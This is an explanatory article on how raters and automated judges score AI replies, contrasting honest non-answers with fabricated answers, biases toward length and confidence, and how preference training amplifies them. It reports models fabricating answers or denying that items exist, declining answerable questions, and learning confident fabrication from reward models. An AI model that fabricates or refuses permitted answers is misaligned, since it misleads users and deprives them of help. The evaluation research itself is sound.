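Human raters using a five-point scale also apply a penalty for wrong answers, usually without having agreed on it. If a rater gives a 1 both to honest non-answers and to wrong answers, the wrong answers carry no extra penalty, as in the first row. The incentive is worse if the rater doesn't check the documents. A fabricated leave rule that sounds right might get a 4, three points more than the assistant would get for admitting that it found no rule.

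These point systems also give an honest non-answer 0 points when no better reply is possible. This does no harm when two systems get the same questions, but it lowers the average score of an assistant whose users often ask about things its documents don't cover.

### Automated judges that mark non-answers down

Some automated judges mark down honest non-answers because their instructions require it. For the Danish encyclopedia, Hussain and Nielbo used a language model to score faithfulness (whether the sources support the reply) and answer relevance from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of the two. The model is instructed to give a 1 for relevance to any reply that says it cannot find the information, and not to reward a refusal for being transparent. If the search finds no documents, the assistant declines to answer and Hussain and Nielbo set the overall score to 1.

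For relevance alone, the instruction is defensible, since a non-answer doesn't answer the question. The trouble starts when the scores are combined. Read literally, the rules allow these results:

| Reply | Faithfulness | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest non-answer after the search found only off-topic articles | up to 5 | 1 | up to 3 |
| Honest non-answer after the search found nothing | – | – | 1 |
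| Fabricated answer that addresses the question directly | 1 | up to 5 | up to 3 |

A fabricated answer can therefore score as well as an honest non-answer, or two points higher. Hussain and Nielbo do not report how often this happened, and a strict judge might give a fabricated answer a lower relevance score. The encyclopedia's assistant also declines whenever the search finds nothing, so it can't raise its score by guessing in those cases. If another team used the same scoring for a less restricted assistant, that assistant could.

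The rating scale in *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) gives a model a lower score for saying it has too little evidence than for guessing wrongly. Gulaya asked language models to predict how 14 historical figures behaved in situations from the half of each figure's autobiography that the models had not been given. A panel of automated judges, with no human raters, compared each prediction with the book. Their instructions gave a 2 for a wrong prediction and a 1 for a reply that "refuses or [is] off-base".

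Gulaya later checked the scale and reported that its lowest anchor, a score of 1, covered both honest refusals and substantively wrong predictions. The judges also applied this anchor inconsistently, sometimes giving refusals a 2 or a 3, especially when the refusal repeated related facts.

### What counts as declining

To score a non-answer, raters first have to recognize it as one. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 language models on questions about the video game Minecraft. They let the models search only wiki pages from before April 2025, and wrote 300 unanswerable questions from pages created later. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides, although the older pages mention only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. The models replied in three ways:

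- One said that the passages did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists.
- Another said that copper horse armor is not a recognized item, so it provides 0 points.
- A third invented a value of 8 points. The correct value is 4.

Only the first reply is an honest non-answer. The second may sound just as careful, but it treats a gap in the documents as a fact about the game. An assistant could make the same mistake with the parental-leave question by replying "You can't carry leave over" instead of "The handbook has no rule about carrying leave over." The company may have no policy against it, and an employee who believed the reply could lose leave she was entitled to.

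The three annotators, all computer science students, did not always agree when they labeled each of the 70 replies as declining, denying that the item exists, or answering. Their average kappa was 0.57. It rose to 0.67 when Thakur and colleagues merged the first two labels, so only part of the disagreement was about the difference between declining and denying. Nine replies were especially hard to label because they opened with a statement that the context held no answer and followed it with a denial that the item existed. For seven of the nine, at least two annotators chose denial.

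The choice of label can change which model looks more honest. Thakur and colleagues had an automated judge label all the replies, and compared a strict count that includes only honest non-answers with a lenient count that also includes denials. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each of two model families declined after searching the wiki once.

| Models | Strict count | Lenient count |
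|---|---|---|
| Command A | 69.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.1% | 73.9% |

Command A is far ahead under the strict count, but Qwen3.5 is slightly ahead under the lenient one because many of its replies deny that the item exists. A report that a model "declined 74% of unanswerable questions" doesn't show how many of those replies made an unsupported claim.

Replies that decline and then add something useful cause a similar problem. An assistant might say that the handbook has no rule about carrying leave over, but that employees must request parental leave eight weeks in advance. Thakur and colleagues count such a reply as declining as long as it doesn't offer the extra facts as the answer. Foo and colleagues count only explicit declining and treat any attempt to provide information as an answer, even if the information is accurate. A rater using this second definition could reasonably count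 the same reply as an answer.

### Whether the answer is really missing

A clear and polite refusal can still be wrong. One of the Minecraft questions was which creature would make a cave spider run away. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know what scares cave spiders. But the first passage it received says cave spiders are scared of armadillos.

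Such mistakes can be common when an instruction pushes models to decline. In a smaller test, Thakur and colleagues gave models one passage per question and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. But only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they had been written from, so a model that followed the instruction often had to decline.

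Training can have a similar effect. Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to decline when the documents do not state the answer, raised one small model's rate of correct non-answers from 36% to 89%. But the trained model attempted only 44% of the answerable questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because this test accepts answers from the model's own knowledge and its training had not allowed for them. Still, a rater who gave every polite refusal a 5 would reward a model for withholding answers it could have given.

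Ideally, raters would check the knowledge base themselves. They can do this with a 40-page handbook, but not with the Danish encyclopedia's roughly 240,000 articles. Evaluators of large collections often rely on lists of the documents known to answer each question. If the search returns none of the listed documents, the evaluators assume that the model did not receive the answer and should decline.

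Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, show that this assumption fails more often as search programs improve. They tested four search programs on 858 questions from conversations and looked at the cases where a program found none of the listed documents. An automated judge found that the retrieved text still contained the answer in 28% of these cases for the weakest program and 72% for the strongest. Better programs leave fewer such cases because they find more of the listed documents, but they also find unlisted documents that contain the answer.

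In one example, a user asked why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meters use an enzyme specific to glucose. The list did not credit this document, so a rater using the list would mark a correct answer as wrong and a refusal as right.

The percentages depend on an automated judge, which may be too generous. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore had a small language model answer the questions from the same retrieved text. For three of the search programs, the model answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when the judge had found the answer in the text, and about 1% without documents. The same pattern appeared more weakly in a test set whose lists came from human annotators. These checks support the direction of the finding more than its exact size.

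Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty by making sure the answer is missing before they ask the question. Foo and colleagues remove the fact and filter out similar questions, so that another entry is unlikely to reveal the answer. Thakur and colleagues use facts added to the wiki after their cut-off date, and check every unanswerable question against the older pages. With both methods, raters know whether the model should decline. A company that rates real conversations can't be sure in advance that the answer is missing, because its users choose the questions.

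### Explaining the gap or pointing elsewhere

An honest non-answer can say more than "I found nothing". The assistant could reply to the parental-leave question in any of these ways:

1. "I could not find an answer."
2. "The page on parental leave covers its length and how to request it, but has no rule about carrying it over."
3. "The page on parental leave has no rule about carrying it over. The personnel office handles questions about leave."

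The second reply lets the employee and the rater see what the assistant checked. The third also gives her a next step, so it is arguably the most useful in Sun and colleagues' sense of the word. The caregivers surveyed by Huang and colleagues often found such information lacking, but they were rating medical answers, not replies that declined to answer.

It is unknown whether raters would score the third reply higher. The closest evidence comes from Gulaya's automated judges, which were more likely to overrate a refusal if it repeated related facts. This suggests that added material can raise a score, but not that it helped anyone. Under the Danish judge's instructions, all three replies would get a 1 for relevance.

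Researchers could easily test this with people by showing the three replies to different raters, along with the handbook, and having them score helpfulness on the same scale. They would also need a version padded with irrelevant text, because raters might reward length rather than the explanation. Every version should sound equally confident, since hedged wording can lower scores on its own.

An assistant that refers the user elsewhere may also make up the referral. If the handbook doesn't say who handles questions about leave, the assistant may invent an office or a phone number. The reply would still be honest about the missing answer, but a rater who liked the next step might not notice that it was invented. A referral should count in the assistant's favor only if the knowledge base supports it.

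### A poor service or a poor model

The rater who gave the parental-leave reply a 1 has a good argument, because the employee still didn't know whether she could carry her leave over. If the company wants to know how well its assistant serves employees, the low score is accurate, and a high score could hide the need for a new handbook rule. Also, if raters rewarded every honest non-answer, an assistant with an empty knowledge base could earn top marks by truthfully declining every question.

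The same score is misleading as a measure of the language model, which did not write the handbook. A better model restricted to the same handbook would also have to decline or make up an answer, so replacing the model would not help the employee.

The Danish encyclopedia shows how far the two measures can differ. Hussain and Nielbo compared several methods of searching it on 1,000 real queries, using the same language model to write the answers. The table shows the automated judge's scores for two of the methods.

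| Search method | Queries for which it found documents | Average score, all queries | Average score, answered queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search by meaning | 62.6% | 3.06 | 4.29 |
| Search using a hypothetical answer written by a language model | 86.4% | 3.94 | 4.41 |

Every query for which the search finds no documents scores 1, so the overall average for the basic search is 0.626 × 4.287 + 0.374 × 1 = 3.06. The two methods are 0.89 points apart on all queries but only 0.12 apart on answered ones. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that they designed their scoring to make finding documents the dominant factor. The larger gap matters to readers of the encyclopedia, who get an answer more often with the second method. But it is a poor measure of how well the language model writes answers, since both methods used the same model.

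Leaving out the non-answers doesn't measure the model fairly either, because a model that answered only the ten easiest questions and declined the rest could get a perfect average. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, like Cohere's, are fairer, although a model can also fail an answerable question because the search didn't find the passage with the answer.

The cause of a non-answer determines who can fix it. If the handbook has no rule, the personnel office has to write one. If the rule is there but the search missed it, the company needs a better search program. A low score counts against the language model only if the model received the rule and still declined to answer, as Gemini did with the cave spider. The employee may read the same sentence in all three cases and have equal reason to be dissatisfied, so the company cannot identify the cause from her rating alone.

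## How length, confidence and first impressions enter helpfulness scores

A rater can know what a criterion means and still not apply it. Suppose a rubric defines accuracy as agreement with the staff handbook. An employee asks how many days off she gets for moving house, and the assistant tells her two, in three friendly, well-organized paragraphs. The handbook allows only one day. A rater who knows the definition but likes the reply might still give it a 5 for accuracy without opening the handbook.

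### How separate criteria merge into one impression

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a general impression of something influences judgements about its separate qualities. A bad impression works the same way, so a rater who finds a reply curt may also score its accuracy lower.

The halo effect differs from a misreading. A rater who thinks "accuracy" means giving exact figures has misread the criterion, and a clearer definition might correct her. The rater in the moving-house example already has the right definition. Both raters may record the same wrong score, so researchers can't tell from scores alone which problem occurred. One way to separate the two is to spell out a rule and test whether raters follow it.

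Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked crowdworkers to check replies for several types of error, such as factual errors, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. They told the workers to judge each type separately, and gave the example that correct information unrelated to the request is an error of relevance but not of fact. They then slipped in replies that the same model had written for a different request.

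The workers correctly marked these replies down for irrelevance. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although moving a reply to another request doesn't make it less true or less consistent with itself. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the workers rated the misplaced reply below the other reply in the pair more than 97% of the time. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly decide a reply is bad and then expect it to contain errors of every kind. The test can't rule out that some workers had forgotten the example by the time they rated.

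### Which criteria raters confuse

Oliveira and colleagues, six communication technology researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, recorded which criteria raters mixed up. One collected answers from four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat) and hid the chatbots' names, three rated the answers, and two analysed the ratings. They worked in three rounds and changed the prompts and the rating form each time.

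| Round | Prompts | What the prompts were about | What the raters filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Mostly real events, such as the 2024 Olympics, with no single right answer | A score from 1 to 5 and an explanation for each named criterion |
| 2 | 7 | Everyday problems, such as a delayed bus | A score from 1 to 5 and an explanation for each of 20 questions, without the criteria's names |
| 3 | 6 | Prompts designed to mislead, such as questions about invented events | Yes or no to whether the answer had errors, flaws or gaps, and a description of the problem |

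The analysts compared the scores with the explanations. For instance, if a rater justified a correctness score by complaining that the answer was too short, the analysts could conclude that the rater had judged depth instead. The table shows the confusions they found in the first two rounds.

| Criterion on the form | Confused with in round 1 | Confused with in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (each step follows from the last) | Correctness, depth, disambiguation | – |
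| Correctness | Depth, bias, consistency | Up-to-dateness |
| Consistency | Agreement, entailment | – |
| Agreement (no contradictions) | Depth, bias | – |
| Depth | Bias, agreement, disambiguation, correctness, naturalness | Comprehensiveness |
| Relevance | Agreement, depth, bias, consistency, entailment | – |
| Understanding | Naturalness | – |
| Bias | Relevance | – |
| Toxicity | Groundedness | – |
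| Groundedness | Depth | – |
| Up-to-dateness | Depth, disambiguation | Groundedness |
| Usefulness | – | Topic relation, general credibility |
| Comprehensiveness | – | Agreement |
| Topic relation | – | Reliability |

In the first round, raters confused depth with six of the other ten criteria in the table. They seem to have scored many qualities by how much detail the answer gave.

The rating form probably caused some of these confusions. To score agreement, raters had to judge whether the information was justified, explained and free of contradictions, so a rater who took off points for too little explanation was answering the question as written. In the first round, raters scored up-to-dateness by judging whether the answer gave its information without any sign that data were lacking, and the question didn't mention dates. One entry may not be a confusion, because the form listed comprehensiveness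 as another name for depth.

The relevance scores are harder to explain this way, because raters only had to judge whether the information was relevant. One prompt was a request for help planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms, with travel possible only in mid-May. LeChat suggested three blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. All three raters scored the answer as relevant.

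For the second round, the researchers removed the criteria's names and reworded some questions to reduce the raters' workload. The analysts recorded fewer kinds of confusion, but raters still mixed up criteria and disagreed widely. One prompt asked for a travel schedule that would get someone to a meeting on time. The first rater gave one answer the lowest score for relevance and complained that it had no actual train schedule. The second noted that the timetable and travel costs were missing but gave a middle score. The third gave the highest score and no comment. The first two noticed the same fault but disagreed about how much it mattered, and their complaints were arguably about completeness rather than relevance.

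The raters' reasons still differed in the third round, which used a yes/no form. Asked about laws restricting AI in public schools, LeChat replied that no law forbade it and mentioned an existing Portuguese measure. All three raters found fault with the answer, but one called it outdated, one incomplete and one off-topic.

Another prompt in that round asked about an AI and democracy summit that never took place. LeChat replied briefly and correctly that there was no such event. One rater faulted it for giving no justification, and another seems to have wanted more information. Gemini described the invented summit's outcomes and cited credible sources on related topics, and not every rater noticed that the event didn't exist.

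The study shows which confusions can happen but not how common they are, because it had only three raters, all from one research team, and doesn't report how often each confusion occurred. The analysts also had to infer the raters' thinking from short comments. The prompts changed along with the form, so the smaller number of confusions in round two may not be due to the simpler form. Both the raters and the analysts reported an overwhelming workload, which may have led the raters to rely more on general impressions.

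### Refusals weigh more than factual errors

If separate scores blend into a general impression, it matters what that impression is based on. Hosking and colleagues studied this with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers checked the texts for ten types of error, and a different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

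The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall scores from the errors:

predicted score = score without errors − sum of the weights of the errors present

Each error type's weight is an estimate of how much the overall score drops if a text contains that error. The method, Lasso, sets a weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types kept a weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The four types with zero weight, such as harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result doesn't show that raters ignore them.

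When a factual error doesn't lower a score, the rater may have missed it rather than judged it unimportant. A refusal is obvious, but raters have to look up a false statement to catch it, and the workers who gave overall scores had no instructions to look anything up. Even among those who did check for errors, agreement was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

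Overall scores from workers who had first checked for errors were more closely related to almost every type of error than were scores from workers who hadn't checked. Raters' judgments of overall quality therefore depend partly on what they were asked to look for first.

The large weight for refusals doesn't directly show how raters treat honest non-answers. The instructions counted a refusal as an error only if the request was reasonable, not if it was unsafe or impossible. An assistant that says the handbook has no rule on carrying leave over has not refused anything, but its reply resembles a refusal. A rater who goes by first impressions might react to it the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

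### Longer and more detailed answers

Length is one of the easiest qualities to judge at a glance. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, overall scores rose with the length of the text until repetition became a problem. The raters in Portugal also liked long answers. One wrote that an answer was too brief to be fully justified, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. The raters also tended to trust answers with many references. DeepSeek's answer about the April 2025 blackout in Portugal and Spain was missing 48 of its sources but still averaged close to 5.

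The preference for length has limits. In the caregiver survey by Huang and colleagues, complaints that answers were too long or slow to get to the point were about as common as complaints about missing detail.

A long answer may also deserve its higher score because it contains more useful information. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from a test in which language models were given 40 prompts, most of which called for a detailed explanation or advice. The prompts were then repeated with a trivial restriction such as "do not use any commas", and the models' answers were often much shorter. In one example, the answer from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, fell from 685 tokens (words or parts of words) to 297.

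Ten raters with scientific or technical training compared restricted and unrestricted answers without knowing which was which. They scored six qualities from 1 to 10 for 960 pairs of answers from three models. For the Llama model, the restrictions lowered the average score for comprehensiveness by 27.0% and for helpfulness by 27.4%. The researchers conclude that comprehensiveness is a good main measure of the damage. However, the two drops would also be similar if raters formed a single impression of each answer and used it to score both qualities.

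Two other results suggest that the raters noticed a real loss. In a sample of 192 pairs, an automated check found that the shorter answers kept only about half of the facts in the longer ones. The raters' scores for information, including correctness and helpfulness, also fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their scores for verbosity and readability. A pure halo effect would have lowered all six scores by similar amounts.

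The prompts make it hard to tell whether raters would also equate helpfulness with comprehensiveness on other kinds of prompts. When someone asks for an explanation of a complicated subject, a thorough answer usually is more helpful. The two qualities should differ when a short answer is best. If an employee asks whether she can carry leave over, "The handbook has no rule on carrying leave over" gives her all the information the handbook has, but few raters would call it comprehensive. A rater who uses comprehensiveness as a stand-in for helpfulness will give this reply a low score for both.

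### Confident and uncertain wording

People may also believe a claim more readily if it sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues tested this by having five models write in different tones. In one hidden instruction, they told the models to respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, as if unfamiliar with the topic. In another, they told them to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive.

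Crowdworkers checked the texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

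The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. They missed errors in every version, but their error rate was 22 percentage points lower than the researchers' for assertive texts and only about 5 points lower for cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 texts in each version. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have affected their judgement.

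Texts rated as more assertive generally also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this preference may be justified, because the instruction to be cautious made models sound ignorant even when they weren't. For example, one of Cohere's models gave a recipe for sloe gin with no instruction about tone. When told to be cautious, it said it didn't know much about making sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. A low score for this answer is fair, and doesn't show that raters would mark down a model for admitting real ignorance.

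Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people react to expressions of certainty and uncertainty when they can't see the answer. They asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the start of an AI assistant's reply. Participants then chose whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up later.

Participants relied on the assistant nearly 90% of the time when its reply began with an expression of certainty, such as "I'm certain it's". They chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" about as often as on expressions of certainty, so leaving out any sign of doubt has nearly the same effect as claiming to be certain.

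### What people expect before they start

Some impressions form before a person has read any answers. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants first saw a page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a more capable or a less capable model. They then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

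Before using the model, participants who saw an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who saw an understated one. After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them, but a gap remained. The description made no measurable difference to the quality of what participants produced, which depended on the model's actual capability. An automated judge scored that quality, and the researchers checked its scores against human ratings on a subset of the work.

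Morabito and colleagues also found that the quality of the finished work was not a statistically significant predictor of the change in each participant's ratings, but participants never saw how the judge had scored their work. Ratings rose more if participants said that the model had met or exceeded their expectations, and if they had become more confident about working with it. These associations don't prove that expectations caused the change, because a participant who enjoyed the session may have answered all the questions more generously.

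The questionnaires asked how useful, easy to use and intelligent the model was, rather than how helpful a particular answer was. Oliveira and colleagues and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues both hid which model wrote each answer, so the model's reputation couldn't sway their raters. Reputation is more likely to affect scores when a company asks employees to rate an assistant they know by name. If the company has announced that the assistant can answer any question about the handbook, an honest non-answer may disappoint an employee more than if she had expected gaps.

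### How biased ratings can affect training

Developers train language models with reward models, which learn from human choices between answers, so a bias in those choices can carry over to the language models.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such a bias in four datasets used to train a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the answers raters chose and in those they rejected.

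| Type of expression | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Expressions of certainty and uncertainty were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts that expressed uncertainty 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. They also preferred plain texts to those that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty but did not favor certainty.

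The raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, language models were right in 53% of the answers where they expressed certainty and 32% of those where they expressed uncertainty. If the same was true in the datasets, raters who rejected an uncertain answer were often rejecting a wrong one. The counts don't account for correctness. One of the four datasets is described as synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

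The reward model showed a stronger preference. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with replies that differed in how certain they sounded. Plain statements averaged a score of 4.03, replies that expressed certainty 0.82 and replies that expressed uncertainty −1.86. A language model trained to get high scores from this reward model would learn to avoid phrases like "I think it's" and state its answers plainly, and users tend to interpret plain statements as confident.

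Training can also turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose raters choose a fabricated answer over an honest non-answer in 60% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will learn to score the fabricated answer higher by

reward difference = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Developers then train the language model to increase its reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If a number β sets the strength of the penalty and training runs to its theoretical optimum, the odds of fabricating rather than declining become

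new odds = old odds × exp(reward difference / β)

If a model was equally likely to do either, its old odds are 1. With β = 0.1, the new odds are exp(4.1), or about 60 to 1, so the model would fabricate in about 98% of these cases. The actual rate may differ because training usually stops short of this optimum and the reward model also learns from many other comparisons. But a 60% preference among raters doesn't necessarily produce a model that fabricates 60% of the time.

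Zhou and colleagues found that versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 that had not been trained on human preferences used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the versions trained on preferences did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which had this training, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

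These results come from models and datasets available in 2023, and the exact figures apply only to those. They also concern uncertain wording more than honest non-answers. A reward model that penalizes "I think you can carry leave over, but I'm not sure" wouldn't necessarily penalize "The handbook has no rule on carrying leave over," which is a confident statement about the handbook. Still, when a model learns to avoid phrases like "I'm not sure," users lose one signal that its answer may be wrong.

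In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, misplaced confidence had a lasting effect on users. Participants answered 50 questions with an assistant's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. For one group, the assistant confidently gave five wrong answers among the first 20 questions. For another, it sounded unsure of five correct answers. After that, its wording matched its accuracy for both groups. When the wording was reliable, the group that had seen unnecessary doubt made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 86% for the group that had seen false confidence.

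## How a misreading changes averages and rankings, and how to detect it

A rater who marks down an honest non-answer changes the score of one reply. How much this changes the published average depends on how many raters do it and how many replies are non-answers.

### How far the average moves

Three numbers determine the change in a system's mean score:

- p, the share of questions that are unanswerable
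- m, the share of raters who misread the criterion
- d, the number of points an honest non-answer loses when a rater misreads the criterion

If a share m of the raters each take off d points, the average score of a non-answer falls by m × d. Only a share p of the replies are non-answers, so the mean over all questions falls by

shift = p × m × d

Suppose 20% of the questions are unanswerable, a quarter of the raters misread "helpful", and those raters give a 1 where the designers intended a 5. The mean falls by 0.2 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.2 points, which is more than the 0.12-point gap between the two search methods for the Danish encyclopedia on the queries they answered.

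The formula assumes that the system declines every unanswerable question and that all raters score the same mix of replies. If the system declines only half of the unanswerable questions, p should be half as large. If one rater scores most of the non-answers, her reading of the criterion counts for more than her share of the panel.

### When the worse system comes first

This misreading can reverse a ranking because it doesn't lower the scores of a system that fabricates answers. In the invented example below, 20% of the questions are unanswerable and the designers want raters to reward honest non-answers.

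| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on answerable questions | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| What it does with unanswerable questions | Declines honestly | Fabricates an answer |
| Score for doing so | 5 if the rater reads the criterion as intended, 1 if not | 1 if the rater catches the fabrication, 4 if not |

System A's mean falls as more raters misread the criterion:

A = 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × (5 − 4m) = 4.2 − 0.8m

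System B's mean depends on whether raters catch its fabrications:

B, fabrications caught = 0.8 × 4.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.48

B, fabrications not caught = 0.8 × 4.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.08

When no raters misread the criterion, A leads by 0.72 points if raters catch the fabrications and by 0.12 if they don't. Dividing A's lead by p × d, which is 0.8 here, gives the share of raters misreading the criterion at which the lead disappears. A falls behind when that share exceeds 90% if raters catch the fabrications, or 15% if they don't.

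Real raters will catch only some fabrications. If they catch one in five, B scores 3.96 and A loses its lead once 30% of raters misread the criterion. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found, so a low catch rate is realistic when raters have no source to check. A rater who never opens the handbook may both miss fabrications and mark down honest non-answers.

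If the company instead wants to know how often employees get their questions settled, the 1s are correct and A's score should be 3.4. B would then lead narrowly even if raters caught every fabrication, because it does slightly better on answerable questions.

### Why more raters do not remove the error

Adding raters usually makes an average more reliable because accidental high and low scores tend to cancel out. A shared misreading pushes scores in one direction, so it doesn't cancel. If a quarter of the people in a pool misread the criterion, about a quarter of any large panel from that pool will too. A's score then settles near 4.0 as the panel grows.

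A larger panel can make the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose raters miss B's fabrications, so that B scores 4.08, and a quarter of the pool misreads the criterion. A comes first only if fewer than 15% of the panel misread it. This may happen by chance in a small panel, but it becomes less likely as the panel grows.

| Raters drawn at random from the pool | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 42% |
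| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | Less than 1% |

With 100 raters, the margin of error around A's score would also be narrow, making the wrong result look well supported. Adding test questions wouldn't help, because the raters would misread the criterion on those too.

Taking the majority vote instead of the average helps only if most raters read the criterion as intended, which the designers can't know from the votes. If a quarter of a large panel gives honest non-answers a 1 and the rest give them a 5, the majority score is 5 and the error disappears. But if 60% misread the criterion, the majority score is 1 and A loses the full 0.8 points, compared with 0.48 under averaging.

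### What agreement between raters can hide

Researchers often report inter-rater agreement as evidence that their ratings are reliable. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same score. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially if both raters give mostly 4s and 5s. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

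Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept her own mix of scores but handed them out at random.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skip items. Researchers can also choose how much each disagreement counts. With squared differences, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

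Neither measure can detect a misreading that everyone shares. If all raters give every honest non-answer a 1, they agree perfectly.

If only some raters misread the criterion, agreement falls, but perhaps not by much. Two raters drawn from a large pool read it differently with probability 2m(1 − m). If they agree on all other items, then

average raw agreement = 1 − 2 × p × m × (1 − m)

If 20% of questions are unanswerable and half the raters misread the criterion, this is 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 90%. The table also shows the other measures for system A, assuming that a quarter of its answers to answerable questions get a 5, half get a 4 and a quarter get a 3.

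| | No rater misreads | Half misread | All misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A's mean score | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa, average over pairs of raters | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |

Raw agreement of 90% and a kappa of 0.86 would reassure most readers, even though half the raters have misread the criterion. This form of kappa treats a 1 against a 5 the same as a 4 against a 5. Alpha with squared differences drops sharply because the few disagreements are as large as the scale allows. A low alpha alongside high raw agreement is therefore a reason to check which items have the large gaps.

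In a real study, raters would also disagree about ordinary answers, which would lower all three measures and make the pattern harder to see. Calculating agreement only on the unanswerable questions removes most of this noise. In the example, raw agreement on those questions is 50%.

### Separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions

Evaluators should also report mean scores separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because a single average depends on the mix of questions even if no rater misreads the criterion. Suppose raters read the criterion as intended but miss B's fabrications. If 20% of the questions are unanswerable, A leads by 4.20 to 4.08, but if 5% are, B leads by about 4.10 to 4.05. Two teams with equally careful raters could therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders.

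With separate scores for questions the handbook answers and questions it doesn't, a company can calculate the average for its own mix. If 30% of its employees' questions have no answer in the handbook, it can weight the two scores at 70% and 30%.

Separate figures show where to look for a misreading, but they don't correct it. An average of 3 can hide a split between 5s and 1s, as in the parental-leave case, so the designers should also publish the spread of scores and compare each rater's average on answerable questions with their average on honest non-answers. A rater who averages 4 on the first and 1 on the second probably reads "helpful" as "the user got what she asked for".

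This comparison works only if someone has checked, at least for a sample, which questions are unanswerable.

### Separating severity from a reaction to non-answers

Comparing raters' averages is less reliable when each rater scores different answers. A rater may have a low average because she is strict, received poor answers, or mostly scored a difficult criterion. A statistical model called the many-facet Rasch model estimates these influences together.

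*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to summaries rated from 1 to 5. For each step on the scale, it compares the chance of a score c + 1 with the chance of the score just below it, c:

ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

- θ (theta) is the quality of the summary, or of any other text that raters score.
- ρ (rho) is the rater's severity.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good scores are hard to get.
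- τ (tau) is the threshold for moving from c to c + 1, with a separate value for each step.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the right side is 0.5, so she is about 1.6 times (exp(0.5)) as likely to give a 5 as a 4. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right side is −0.5 and the ratio falls to about 0.6.

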